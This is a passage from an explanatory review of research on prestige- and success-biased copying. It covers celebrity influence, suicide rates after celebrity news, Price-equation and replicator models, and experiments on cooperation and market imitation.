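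Celebrity endorsements improved people's attitudes to the product by 0.24 standard deviations compared with no endorsement. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone who saw the celebrity would like the product more than someone who didn't about 57% of the time. Quality seals and awards did better than celebrities.

The effects varied widely around these averages. Celebrities had more influence when they suited the product, such as an attractive model advertising cosmetics rather than an athlete advertising a guitar. This resembles the quiz participants' preference for people with prestige in the same topic. Celebrities also had more influence when they only appeared with the product than when they openly recommended it. That fits Henrich's proposal that people distrust claims unsupported by the speaker's own actions, though consumers may simply resist an obvious sales pitch. No single experiment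 compared the two kinds of endorsement, so other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

Attention alone is a poor explanation for the improved attitudes. On average, celebrities did not make people more aware of the product, although this average comes from only about ten measurements. Experiments also typically make everyone look at the advertisement, whereas on a real street a famous face may matter mainly because it makes people look.

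It is also unclear whether endorsements work through copying. Someone may like a perfume more because it appeared next to an actor she finds pleasant, without wanting to copy the actor. Most endorsement experiments measured attitudes and intentions, and few recorded purchases. Even if she buys the perfume, she has adopted only one thing from the actor, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people copy many of a person's traits.

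Newer research on social media partly separates influence from engagement. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* finds that influencers with small or medium followings are better at getting people to engage with their posts, while those with large followings have more effect on intentions to buy. A prestige bias would produce the second result, because a large following is a second-order cue. But people who intend to buy may not do so, and influencers with large followings may differ from the others in the products they promote or in how professionally they promote them.

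Celebrities may also influence opinions, which are closer to values than a choice of perfume is. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite experiments by Arnocky and others (2018), whose title reports that celebrity opinion influences public acceptance of human evolution. This would be trust outside the celebrity's field, since acting does not teach anyone biology. An experimenter can separate agreement from attention by having the same celebrity support a claim in front of some participants and reject it in front of others. Both groups have the same reason to pay attention, so if their opinions move in opposite directions, attention cannot be the whole explanation. But a change of opinion on a questionnaire may not last beyond the session, and Acerbi and Tehrani found that famous names made no difference to how much people liked quotations.

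### Deaths by suicide after celebrity news

The most serious evidence that people may copy harmful behavior comes from research on suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after news reports. Across 14 of these studies, which typically followed the rate for four weeks, the suicide rate in the general population was 13% higher after the media reported that a celebrity had died by suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%).

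For reporting on suicide in general, the rate rose by only 0.2% with each additional article, and the confidence interval includes no increase. The 13% increase after a celebrity's death describes all the coverage of that death, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that fame makes the difference. If each article added 0.2%, about 61 articles would together produce a 13% increase, and a celebrity's death can easily receive that much coverage. The studies of general reporting also typically followed the rate for only a day.

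The studies compare whole populations, so they do not show whether the people who died had followed the news or admired the celebrity. The rates therefore cannot show whether copying or attention explains the increase. Some people may have identified with the celebrity and imitated them. Others may already have been vulnerable and suffered from weeks of coverage of a distressing subject, regardless of who had died. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found large differences between studies and some signs of publication bias.

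If imitation explains part of the increase, it is a clear case of harmful copying that has nothing to do with success. It is also very rare. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies estimated 2.6 extra deaths per million people in the month after such reports. That matters a great deal for public health, but it does not suggest that most admirers copy whatever a celebrity does.

Journalists can reduce the risk without knowing which explanation is right. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues recommend guidelines that advise journalists not to glorify suicide or report the same death repeatedly, and to say where people can find help and that suicide is preventable.

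### Is broad copying cheap insurance?

Defenders of broad copying can accept that it sometimes spreads useless or harmful traits. If only one of a successful person's ten habits causes their success, an onlooker who doesn't know which one can copy all ten to be sure of including it. The benefit of that habit may outweigh the drawbacks of the other nine.

The value of copying all ten habits depends on the probability, *q*, that the useful one would also work for the learner. If the learner gains *B* when the useful habit works and loses *c* for each habit copied, copying all ten yields *qB* − 10*c* on average. This is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 10*c*/*B*. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 2 per habit, *q* has to be above 20%. A boy who copies a hunter from his own village, where *q* might be 80%, gains 60 on average. If he copies a singer on another continent, and *q* is 10%, he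 loses 10 on average.

Copying everything also makes sense only if the useless habits do little harm. If one of the hunter's useless habits does harm of 70 instead of 2, as a dangerous drug might, the boy who copies everything loses 8 on average, even though the hunter is his neighbour. So the defence justifies copying charms and haircuts, but not habits that a learner can see are dangerous.

A second defence of trusting people outside their field is that some abilities help in many fields. Henrich and Gil-White, in a passage that Brand and colleagues quote, give the example of a martial art, which may teach someone to control his emotions. The quiz gives this some support, because people who knew more about one topic tended to know more about the others. Under both defences, the learner can be wrong about a particular habit as long as successful people nearby have enough useful habits to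 make copying them worthwhile on average.

### Have mass media broken the link?

That link is plausible in a small community. The two Fijian villages had no television at the time of the study, and no villager named an adviser from outside their own group of related clans. The advisers fished the same waters and planted the same crops as the villagers, who had seen them for years, including on bad days.

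Jiménez and Mesoudi, drawing on Barkow and others (2012) and on Acerbi, argue that digital media make broad copying much riskier. In their example, a teenager in a developing country might follow a singer or film star from the United States, or even the leader of a terrorist group, instead of neighbours whose skills suit local life.

Mass media could do this in several ways. A singer's audience lives in conditions unlike hers, which lowers *q*. Fans see the parts of her life that she or her publicist chooses to show, so they may copy her clothes and never see the hours of practice. They also see that millions of people follow her, but many follow her because others do, so a million followers may have no more independent evidence about her judgement than one has.

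This is a good argument that the old conditions no longer hold, but it doesn't show that people now copy celebrities indiscriminately. Players in the quiz distinguished sharply between topics, and celebrities who did not suit a product had less influence on what people thought of it. Jiménez and Mesoudi themselves describe the evidence that celebrities have influence outside their fields as anecdotal. But media audiences are so large that a celebrity who influences one viewer in a thousand can still spread a habit to more people than any village hunter could.

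People may also stop relying on fame once they have experience of their own. Acerbi's *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (2016) describes a visitor to a strange town who looks for a restaurant full of customers, but no longer needs to watch where others go once he has found a favourite. If people use prestige in the same way, celebrities should mislead them mainly about things they cannot easily check. Values are a likely example, because it is much harder to find out whether a celebrity's views on honesty or marriage are worth adopting than to judge a restaurant after a few meals.

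Breadth can even be an advantage for some modern questions. Brand and colleagues suggest that a well-known thinker with wide interests might be as informative about climate policy as a climate scientist, because the policy involves politics and logistics as well as data. Their quiz did not test this, since each question belonged to one topic. The suggestion would hold only for thinkers whose prestige came from good judgement, and their audiences can rarely tell whether it did.

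A direct test would follow communities as they gain access to television or smartphones. Researchers could repeat Henrich and Broesch's interviews before and after, and also ask villagers whom they admire and whose habits they have taken up. The new media might lead villagers to admire distant celebrities while they still go to the best spear fisher about fishing. Their answers about habits would then show whether they had also taken up the celebrities' habits.

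## Which traits spread when a population copies the successful?

A trait spreads when the people who attract copiers have it more often than others do, whether or not it helped them succeed. This happens even if people copy only some of what successful people do, because their choices add up across the population.

Suppose 20 of the 100 adults in a village are good hunters. Fifteen of the good hunters wear a useless charm, and so do 20 of the other 80 adults, so 35% of all the adults wear it. A new generation of 100 grows up, and each newcomer copies one adult in every respect. If all the newcomers copy a good hunter, about 75% of them will wear the charm, because 75% of the good hunters do. If half copy a good hunter and half copy an adult at random, about 55% will wear it, halfway between 75% and 35%.

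### The covariance formula

The population geneticist George Price found an equation that gives the change for any trait. To apply it, give each adult a *z* of 1 for wearing the charm or 0 for not wearing it, and let *w* be the number of newcomers who copy that adult. The new share of charm-wearers is the number of newcomers who copy a wearer divided by the number who copy anyone, which equals the average of *wz* divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of *z*, gives

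Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here Δ*p* is the change in the trait's share and *w̄* is the average number of copiers per adult. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between attracting copiers and having the trait, which is the average of *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive if people with the trait attract more copiers, on average, than people without it.

If every newcomer copies a good hunter, each good hunter has five copiers on average and nobody else has any. The average of *wz* is then 15 × 5 / 100 = 0.75, the covariance is 0.75 − 1 × 0.35 = 0.40, and the charm's frequency rises by 40 percentage points. If half the newcomers copy good hunters and the other half copy at random, good hunters average three copiers each and everyone else averages half a copier. The covariance falls to 0.20, and the charm's frequency rises by 20 points.

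The formula has no term for the cause of success. The charm would gain the same 40 points if it steadied the hunter's aim, as long as the same people wore it and attracted the same number of copiers. The same is true of values. If 15 of the good hunters and 20 of the others told rivals the truth about where the game was, honesty would also rise from 35% to 75%, and lying would rise by the same amount if those 35 people lied instead.

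In *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, Baravalle and Luque defend the Price equation as a suitable way to formalise cultural evolution, although it has no definite empirical content. The equation is true of any population, so it cannot predict whom people will copy, and researchers have to recalculate the covariance for each generation.

Whether the charm keeps spreading in the village depends on whether newcomers learn to hunt by copying. If they do, and half of them always copy a good hunter, the charm's share rises from 55% to 65%, then to 70%, and approaches 75%. By then nearly everyone hunts well, so charm-wearers no longer have an advantage. But if good hunting depends on inborn eyesight, the next generation's good hunters will be no more likely than anyone else to wear the charm, and it will stop spreading at 55%.

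In *Model 4*, Mesoudi simulates the first case with 10,000 people over 150 generations. At the start, 1% of them have a useful trait that raises their earnings by 10%. About 95% of these people also have a neutral trait, compared with about 5% of the rest. As the useful trait spreads to everyone, the neutral one spreads to nearly everyone, which Mesoudi calls cultural hitch-hiking. Without the initial link between the two traits, the neutral one's frequency changes at random. If the useful trait doesn't raise earnings, neither trait spreads. Mesoudi assumes the initial link, but suggests that one could arise by chance in a small population.

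### What weakens the link?

The charm spreads less if people copy traits separately. If every newcomer learns hunting from a good hunter but copies the neckwear of a random adult, the charm stays at about 35%. If 40 newcomers copy everything about a good hunter and the other 60 copy only his hunting, it reaches 51%. Real copying often seems to be selective in this way, since the quiz players distinguished between topics and the children copied a woman's use of objects but not her taste in drinks. Hitch-hiking should therefore be weaker than in simulations where people copy everything, and strongest when learners cannot tell which traits belong together.

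Trial and error also works against useless traits. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* (Bell, 2013) lists "guided variation" as a learning process in which individuals change a trait in a non-random way and then pass on the changed version. The second term in Price's full equation covers changes that occur during or after copying. Suppose 75 newcomers copy the charm, but a third of them later hunt without it, notice no difference and give it up. The charm gains 40 percentage points from copying and loses 25 from trial and error, so it ends at 50%. Where results depend heavily on luck, a hunter would need a long trial to notice that the charm does nothing, and he may never try hunting without it if he believes that taking it off brings bad luck.

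The second term also covers copying errors, which can make useful skills worse. Suppose bows average 60 points for quality, and those of the best bow-makers average 90. If everyone copies the best bow-makers but the copies turn out 40 points worse than the originals, average quality falls to 50. Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues from the case of Tasmania that normally adaptive cultural learning can lead to harmful losses. Societies there lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over about 8,000 years.

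### Copying in proportion to success

A trait that makes its owners less successful should attract fewer copiers. How many fewer depends on how strongly people respond to differences in success. The simplest assumption is that they copy each demonstrator in proportion to his payoff, so a hunter who brings home 6 kg of meat a week attracts twice as many copiers as one who brings home 3 kg.

Let *x* be the share of people with a trait, *f* their average payoff and *f̄* the average payoff of the whole population. In a population of *N* people, those with the trait earn *Nxf* in total, out of the *Nf̄* that everyone earns. They therefore attract *Nxf* / *Nf̄* of the copiers, and the trait's new share is

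*x′* = *x* × *f* / *f̄*

When the number of people who copy someone is proportional to that person's payoff, the covariance formula becomes the replicator equation, which also appears in the study of social dilemmas and of AI training. A trait spreads if people with it earn more than average and declines if they earn less.

If good hunters in the village bring home 6 kg and the others 3 kg, charm-wearers average about 4.3 kg and the village averages 3.6 kg. The charm's share rises from 35% to 0.35 × 4.3 / 3.6, or about 42%. This is a smaller rise than when everyone copies a good hunter, because some people now copy poor hunters.

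Now suppose the charm is so heavy that wearing it reduces a hunter's catch by half a kilo of meat a week. If newcomers copy both hunting skill and charm, its share still rises at first, to about 60% after six generations. But good hunters without the charm bring home slightly more than those who wear it, so their habits slowly spread, and by the twentieth generation the charm is back below 35%. If all 20 good hunters had worn it from the start, newcomers would have had no good hunter without it to copy, and even this harmful charm would have spread to everyone. Copying can therefore get rid of a harmful trait only if some successful people do without it.

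This kind of copying requires people to respond to everyone's payoffs, but real learners may see only a few other people. In *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, Schlag (1998) studied people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs and see one other person's action and result before each new choice. He looked for a simple rule that would raise their expected payoffs whatever the odds. The best rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

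Copying anyone who did better can spread the worse of two options, because it ignores the size of the difference. Suppose one fishing spot always yields 5 fish, while another yields 6 on 80% of days and none on the rest, for an average of 4.8. If fishers always copy anyone who did better that day, then when fishers from the two spots meet, the one from the steady spot switches 80% of the time and the one from the risky spot only 20%, so the risky spot becomes more popular despite its lower average. Under Schlag's rule, a fisher might instead switch with a probability of one fifth for each extra fish the other caught. The chance of moving to the risky spot is then 0.8 × 1/5 = 16%, and the chance of moving to the steady spot is 0.2 × 5/5 = 20%, so the steady spot gains.

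Schlag shows that the replicator equation approximates the result in a large population. Suppose a share *x* of people have trait A, with average payoff *a*, and the rest have trait B, with average payoff *b*. People with different traits meet in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), and the net flow towards A is *kx*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*), where *k* is the chance of switching per unit of payoff difference. Since *a* exceeds the population's average payoff, *f̄*, by (1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*), trait A's share changes by *kx*(*a* − *f̄*). Trait A again grows in proportion to its advantage over the average, although at a different speed than when people copy in direct proportion to payoff.

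*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that the replicator equation fails, even in an infinite population, if the chance of copying is not a linear function of the payoff difference. A widely used rule that allows for noisy choices is non-linear, and problem-solving experiments suggest that people do copy with some noise. In Morgan and colleagues' experiment, copying was far from proportional to accuracy, since the most accurate member of a group received nearly all the influence that came from accuracy. The replicator equation is therefore a good guide to the direction of change, but not necessarily its speed, when copying responds to average payoffs.

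If all 100 newcomers in the village copied only the best hunter, there would be a 75% chance that he wore the charm and they all adopted it, and a 25% chance that he didn't and it disappeared. Averaged across many such villages, 75% of newcomers would still wear the charm, but in any one village either all or none of them would. When a population copies fewer people, the traits that spread depend more on those people's individual quirks.

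### When prestige concentrates on a few people

Prestige can concentrate copying like this even without differences in skill. Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 people who each followed one of two equally good customs. At each of 1,000 steps, everyone chose someone to copy, and occasionally a person switched customs by accident. In one version, prestige was a first-order cue, like a title, and ten people permanently had ten times the prestige of the other 90. In the other, prestige was a second-order cue, the number of times others had copied a person.

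When accidental switches were rare (one in 2,000), first-order and second-order cues produced similar results. One custom took over nearly the whole population, and occasionally the other replaced it. When accidental switches were more common (one in 100), neither custom stayed dominant under first-order cues. Under second-order cues, one custom usually dominated, but which one changed often. With the strongest prestige bias, more than 80% of the population sometimes switched in a single step.

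Nakata and his co-authors attribute the difference to inequality. With ten equally prestigious people, one person's change of custom has little effect. With second-order cues, a few people hold most of the prestige, and when one of them switches, many others follow. The researchers expect fixed but unequal prestige to have a similar effect. If they are right, the difference reflects how unevenly prestige is distributed more than the type of cue, and a steep hierarchy of titles could also produce sudden changes.

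They interpret frequent accidental switching as a sign that people care little about a behaviour, and compare the sudden changes to trends on social networks. If they are right, fashions should change faster than firmly held values. In the simulation, nearly everyone under second-order cues came to copy the same person and continued to do so for the rest of the run, which exaggerates what happens in real life.

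In *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, Egozi and Ram model newcomers who choose demonstrators one after another, giving some weight to success and the rest to prestige, measured by how many earlier newcomers have chosen each demonstrator. If everyone uses the same weights, prestige does not change the number of copiers each demonstrator can expect, because early luck may favour anyone. But it makes the actual numbers much more unequal, which increases the role of chance. Egozi and Ram compare success bias to natural selection and this effect of prestige to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations.

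*Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* finds that if success gets a weight of *α*, a population of *N* people behaves roughly like a population of *αN*. The table uses the paper's formula to calculate the chance that a trait that starts with one person in a population of 1,000 eventually spreads to everyone. The useful trait has a 4.4% advantage in attracting copiers, and the harmful one has an equal disadvantage.

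| Weight on success | Useful trait | Neutral trait | Harmful trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% | About 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

When learners give success only 1% of the weight, a useful trait does little better than a useless one, and a harmful trait is no longer certain to fail. Prestige can still help if learners adjust how much they rely on it. In another of Egozi and Ram's simulations, copiers who chose the best weight for themselves relied more on earlier choices the later their turn came, and made much smaller errors than copiers with a fixed weight. But the simulation calculates these weights using the ideal trait, which real learners do not know.

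Distance can limit how far one person's influence spreads. In a separate simulation by Morgan and colleagues, 400 simulated people copied each other's beliefs, none of which affected fitness. When distance didn't matter and people were sensitive enough to prestige (an exponent of at least 1.5), everyone deferred to one person and shared that person's belief. When people gave less weight to those further away, local groups formed around different leaders. The team estimated an exponent of 2.76 for human participants, well above this threshold. In the experiment, however, accuracy also guided people's choices, and influence was less concentrated than in the simulation.

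A trait's popularity can also keep a better one from spreading. *When Good News Fails in Evolution* (Wu 2026) models people who come across a practice, hear good or bad news about its payoff, and adopt it if the news is good. If people encounter each practice in proportion to its use, practices with higher payoffs grow faster. But popular practices may get disproportionate exposure. Suppose exposure is proportional to the square of a practice's share, and the better of two practices produces good news three times as often as the other. The better practice will spread only if more than a quarter of the population already uses it, because below that share too few people hear the good news about it. The same effect can protect a popular good practice from a more profitable bad one.

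### When the standard of success changes too

The villagers admire good hunting in every generation, but people can also learn from others what to admire. Boyd and Richerson used this to explain how a sign of prestige and the taste for it could grow together. Suppose villagers admire men who grow large yams. A newcomer who learns from such a man may pick up both his growing methods and his admiration for large yams. The skill and the taste then tend to occur in the same people, so when one spreads, the other does too. Biologists have a similar explanation for the peacock's tail, in which long tails and the preference for them are inherited together.

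In a simplified version of the process, suppose the average yam weighs 10 kg but the average villager's ideal is 12 kg. Growers of larger yams attract more copiers, and this advantage is proportional to the gap between the ideal and the actual size. Suppose that at the current 2 kg gap, each extra kilogram brings a grower 20% more copiers than average. By the covariance formula, the average yam then grows by 0.2 times the variance in yam size, and the average ideal grows by 0.2 times the covariance between the size of people's yams and their ideals.

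If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 2, the average yam grows to 10.8 kg and the ideal to 12.4 kg. The gap shrinks to 1.6 kg, and both averages eventually settle at 14 kg. But if the covariance is 6, which is possible when ideals vary more than yams do, the ideal rises to 13.2 kg and the gap widens to 2.4 kg. The faster the average yam grows, the faster the ideal moves away from it. This runaway process continues until growing yams takes too much labour or nobody can grow a larger one. The calculation assumes that the variance and covariance stay constant, which requires a steady supply of new variation.

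Boyd and Richerson's example comes from Pohnpei, a Micronesian island where men gain prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts. The example illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it, because growers would also have competed to produce enormous yams if islanders had always admired the largest ones. Evidence of a runaway process would have to show that the size people admired rose over the generations along with the size of the yams, and that people learned both what to admire and what to grow from the same growers. *Model 4* rightly says only that the process has "perhaps" happened in Micronesia.

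Nakata and colleagues point out that such models do not explain how prestige becomes separate from success. They describe a model by Ihara (2008) in which people give up some reproductive success to gain prestige. This behaviour spreads because others prefer to copy prestigious people, but Ihara assumes the link between the behaviour and prestige. Nakata and colleagues suggest that models in which prestige results from people's copying decisions could show how that link forms or breaks.

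Copying can also inflate the signal that people use to judge success. In Bell's model of a financial market, optimistic speculators buy an asset and pessimistic ones sell it, while other traders buy when its price is below its underlying value and sell when it is above. If speculators copy each other's outlook at random, the balance of optimism and pessimism does not change. If they instead treat a price above the underlying value as a sign that the asset's owners are successful, they copy the owners' optimism and buy. Their buying keeps the price high, which makes the owners look successful to the next copier.

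The market can then settle into a state where every speculator is optimistic and the price stays above the underlying value, if enough of them started out optimistic and other investments do not look more impressive. In Bell's model, the overpricing is smaller when people who judge the asset's value for themselves do more of the trading. He did not test the model on market data.

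## Does copying the highest earners make people more selfish?

In the village of hunters, honesty could spread because the best hunters happened to be honest. The spread of cooperation is harder to explain, because cooperating often lowers a person's own earnings. In a social dilemma, each person earns more by not cooperating, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does.

Researchers often study social dilemmas with a public-goods game. Suppose five people have 20 coins each, and each decides whether to put them into a common pot. An experimenter doubles the coins in the pot and shares them equally among all five, including anyone who put in nothing.

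| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

If four of the five people contribute their 20 coins, the pot grows from 80 to 160 and everyone receives 32. The free rider also keeps his own 20, so he ends with 52. A learner with a success bias will copy him. The first contributor to do so gains 12 coins, but the other four people lose 8 each. If everyone stops contributing, all five end with 20, half of what they would have had if all had contributed.

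Free riders always earn 20 more than the contributors in their own group. So if people copy fellow group members in proportion to earnings, the share of contributors keeps shrinking, according to the replicator equation.

Free riding causes the higher earnings, unlike Bruce's shaved head, which only accompanies his success. Someone who understood the game and cared only about money would free ride without copying anyone. So the example shows that copying high earners can spread selfish conduct, but not that it makes people act more selfishly than they otherwise would. To test that, researchers have to compare people who look at others' earnings with people who learn in some other way.

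### People who look at earnings and people who look at choices

Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (2015), made this comparison with 200 people, mostly students, at the University of Groningen. In the first session, groups of five played several games of 20 rounds, which the researchers presented as choices between two crops. Before every round except the first, players could pay a small fee for up to four pieces of information about the previous round, each showing one person's choice or earnings.

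About 87% of requests were for either the choices of all four other players (frequency-based learning) or both the choices and the earnings of only two of them (success-based learning). Of the 145 people who bought information in all three of the games that involved other players, 69 always favoured choices and 23 always favoured earnings.

A month later, 160 of the participants returned. The researchers sorted them into 16 groups of frequency-based learners, eight groups of success-based learners and eight mixed groups. The games were the same, but the players now chose between two companies to invest in. One game was a social dilemma. In the units of the first session, cooperating cost a player 20 points and gave every group member, including that player, 12. Luck also affected earnings, so a cooperator earned more than a defector in the same group in about a quarter of comparisons.

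In the first round, when nobody had any information, 36% of frequency-based learners and 35% of success-based learners cooperated. Over all 20 rounds, the success-based groups cooperated (*P* = 0.013) and earned (*P* = 0.014) significantly less than the frequency-based groups. Cooperation in the mixed groups was in between.

After looking at earnings, players tended to switch if the opposite choice had earned others much more than their own choice had earned them. This was equally true of cooperators and defectors, but because defection usually earned more, this switching seems to have pushed groups towards defection.

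Among players who looked only at others' choices, those who had just cooperated were more likely to continue if they saw many others cooperating. Those who had just defected switched to cooperation 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw, compared with 16% for defectors who bought no information. These switches helped frequency-based groups keep up their cooperation, and conformity doesn't explain them. Perhaps players who were already thinking of switching were more likely to check what others were doing.

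Van den Berg and colleagues then simulated groups made up entirely of one kind of learner. Like the participants, the simulated players bought information in 36% of rounds, and they responded to it in roughly the same way. The success-based groups ended up cooperating less, however many cooperators they started with. These responses are therefore enough to produce the difference between the groups. But the researchers took them from the participants' own choices, so the simulation is not independent evidence that looking at earnings made the participants respond that way.

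The experiment is also small. Members of a group influence each other, so the 120 people in the two unmixed kinds of group provide only 24 independent results, eight of them from success-based groups. Only 23 people had favoured earnings in every game, so at least 17 of the 40 people in those eight groups had been less consistent. This probably weakened the contrast between the two kinds of group.

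A bigger problem is that the researchers sorted people by their habits instead of assigning the habits at random. People who look at others' earnings may be more competitive to begin with. Cooperation was nearly equal in the first round, which counts against this, but the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a real difference of almost 20 percentage points. An experimenter could settle this by randomly choosing who sees earnings and who sees only choices.

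Field evidence is scarce. Van den Berg and his co-authors cite Lamba (2014), who studied a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages and found support for neither conformity nor copying the successful. They object that the analysis assumed everyone learns in the same way, so it could have missed a mixture of people who conform and people who copy the successful.

### How much do people learn from their own earnings?

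Cooperation usually declines in repeated public-goods games even when nobody can see what the others earn. Burton-Chellew and Guérin investigated why in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022), a study of 616 participants in Lausanne. Groups of four played nine rounds in which the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. A random draw determined what each group saw after every round.

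| What players saw | Number of groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 |

Players who saw only their own earnings reduced their contributions from 49% of their money to 18%, a decline of 3.6 points per round. Those who saw only their groupmates' contributions went from 47% to 29%, a significantly slower decline. Contributions fell by about 1 point per round even when players saw nothing, so seeing their own earnings accounts for roughly 2.6 of the 3.6 points, or a little over two-thirds.

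Many players seem to have contributed at first because they misunderstood the game. Before playing with people, they played one round with computers, which could not benefit from their generosity. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. After the main game, only a quarter correctly answered that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others give. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54% said they had wanted to make themselves as much money as possible.

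These results suggest that players can start to free ride without becoming more selfish. A player may have always wanted to earn as much as possible, and contributed because he thought it would pay. When he learns that it doesn't, he changes his behaviour but not his values.

The Lausanne experiment doesn't show how much copying would add, because players never saw each other's earnings. In Groningen, everyone saw their own earnings, so learning from these can't by itself explain why the success-based groups cooperated less. But success-based learners could compare three people's earnings instead of relying on their own, so they may have worked out sooner that defection earned more. If so, they were using earnings to judge the options, as most participants in McElreath and colleagues' experiment seemed to do, rather than following the example of successful people.

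Van den Berg and colleagues encouraged this approach by telling players that one company performed better than the other and that information about other players could help them find out which. Players may have thought of the task as picking a good investment rather than deciding how to treat four other people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people behave than about what they value.

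### Firms that copy the most profitable firm

Economists have found a similar effect in markets, where copying the highest earner can leave the copiers worse off than ordinary self-interest would. Suppose three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they produce. In the table, the buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

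| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 4,050 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 |

The firms earn the most if they all produce 20 units, but each could then earn more by producing extra. At 30 units each, no firm can increase its profit by changing its own output, so self-interested firms would stay at that level.

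Firms that copy the highest earner would not stop at 30 units each. If one firm goes up to 40, the price falls to 20. That firm now earns 800 instead of 900, but its rivals earn only 600. It has the highest profit because everyone sells at the same price and it sells the most. If its rivals copy it, all three produce 40 units and earn nothing. Unlike a free rider in the public-goods game, the first firm to expand earns less as a result of its own choice.

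In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, Vega Redondo (1996) proved that firms that copy successful rivals and occasionally experiment end up at this highly competitive level of output in the long run. The proof assumes identical firms.

The result also depends on whom the firms watch. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) tested this with 162 participants in Bonn, using the profits that the three-firm market would produce. Participants played 60 rounds in groups of three, with different opponents from round to round. They knew that their earnings depended on their own choice and two other people's, but not how. Some saw the choices and profits of their opponents, some saw those of players in the same role in other groups, and some saw both.

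A firm that compares itself with firms in other markets has no reason to copy the one that went up to 40 units, because that firm earns 800 while firms elsewhere earn 900. Theory therefore predicts profits of 900 when players watch other markets and zero when they watch their rivals. The researchers also simulated players who copied the highest earner 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

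| Whom players watched | Average profit in rounds 31–60 | Average profit in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals in their own market | 605 | 205 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Players in other markets | 805 | 855 |

The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant, although profits had been similar in the first round. But players who watched their rivals earned about three times as much as the simulated copiers, so they were not simply copying the best. In 58% of cases, players either chose the most profitable option they had seen or stuck with their previous choice, compared with the 35% expected by chance. Only about one in ten did so more than 80% of the time.

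Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) report in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that, in theory, even the slightest difference in costs between firms can upset Vega Redondo's result. But when they introduced such differences in an experiment, the highly competitive outcome still predicted what players did. Longer experience may matter more than cost differences, since Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that players who were attracted to imitation at first later learned to behave differently.

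Whether such copying does harm depends on who else is affected. In the three-firm market, moving from 30 units each to 40 costs the firms 2,700 in total profit but gains the buyers 3,150. When fishers share a lake and each copies whoever caught the most, there are no buyers to benefit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega Redondo's result to shared resources like this. The fishers end up acting as if their own catch made no difference to the total, so they overfish.

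### Copying people in richer groups

Looking beyond their own group made the players in Bonn less competitive, and it can also help cooperation spread. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson extended the copying model behind the replicator equation to a population divided into groups. They found that norms that benefit a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions. A group can also combine useful norms that began in different places.

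The public-goods game shows why copying between groups is not enough by itself to spread cooperation. Suppose everyone in one group contributes and ends with 40, while everyone in a neighbouring group free rides and ends with 20. If one member of the poorer group copies the richer group, he will be the only contributor in his own group. He will end with 8 while his groupmates have 28, so nobody will copy him and he will probably stop contributing.

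Punishment can change this. Suppose each contributor fines each free rider 6 coins. If four of the five contribute, the free rider pays 24 and ends with 28, less than the contributors' 32. If only three contribute, each free rider pays 18 and ends with 26, more than the contributors' 24. A learner with a success bias will therefore copy the contributors if at least four people contribute and the free riders otherwise, so either habit can sustain itself once it is common enough.

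The richer group's norm can therefore take hold in the neighbouring group only if about four of the five neighbours adopt it at nearly the same time. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks whether a norm from outside must still benefit individuals to spread within its new group. In this example it must, because the fifth neighbour joins only when contributing earns more than free riding.

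But punishers usually have to pay to fine someone. If each punisher pays 2 coins to fine the free rider, a contributor who leaves the fining to the other three ends with 32 coins, while they end with 30. The free rider, who now pays only 18 in fines, ends with 34 and is again the highest earner. Success-biased learners will therefore first copy people who don't punish and then people who don't contribute. This problem is smaller when free riders are so rare that punishers seldom have to pay.

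In *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, Mesoudi (2018) modelled cooperation among groups that exchange migrants. In this model, copying people with high payoffs could sustain cooperation, but only where there were strong sanctions of the kind that institutions such as courts provide.

Even when copying between groups works, it can spread the wrong norm. If a village is rich because of its soil, neighbours who copy its customs will gain nothing. Another village may be rich because its members cooperate in raiding other villages. That norm benefits the group, but it isn't good, because it harms outsiders.

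### Leaders whose followers copy them

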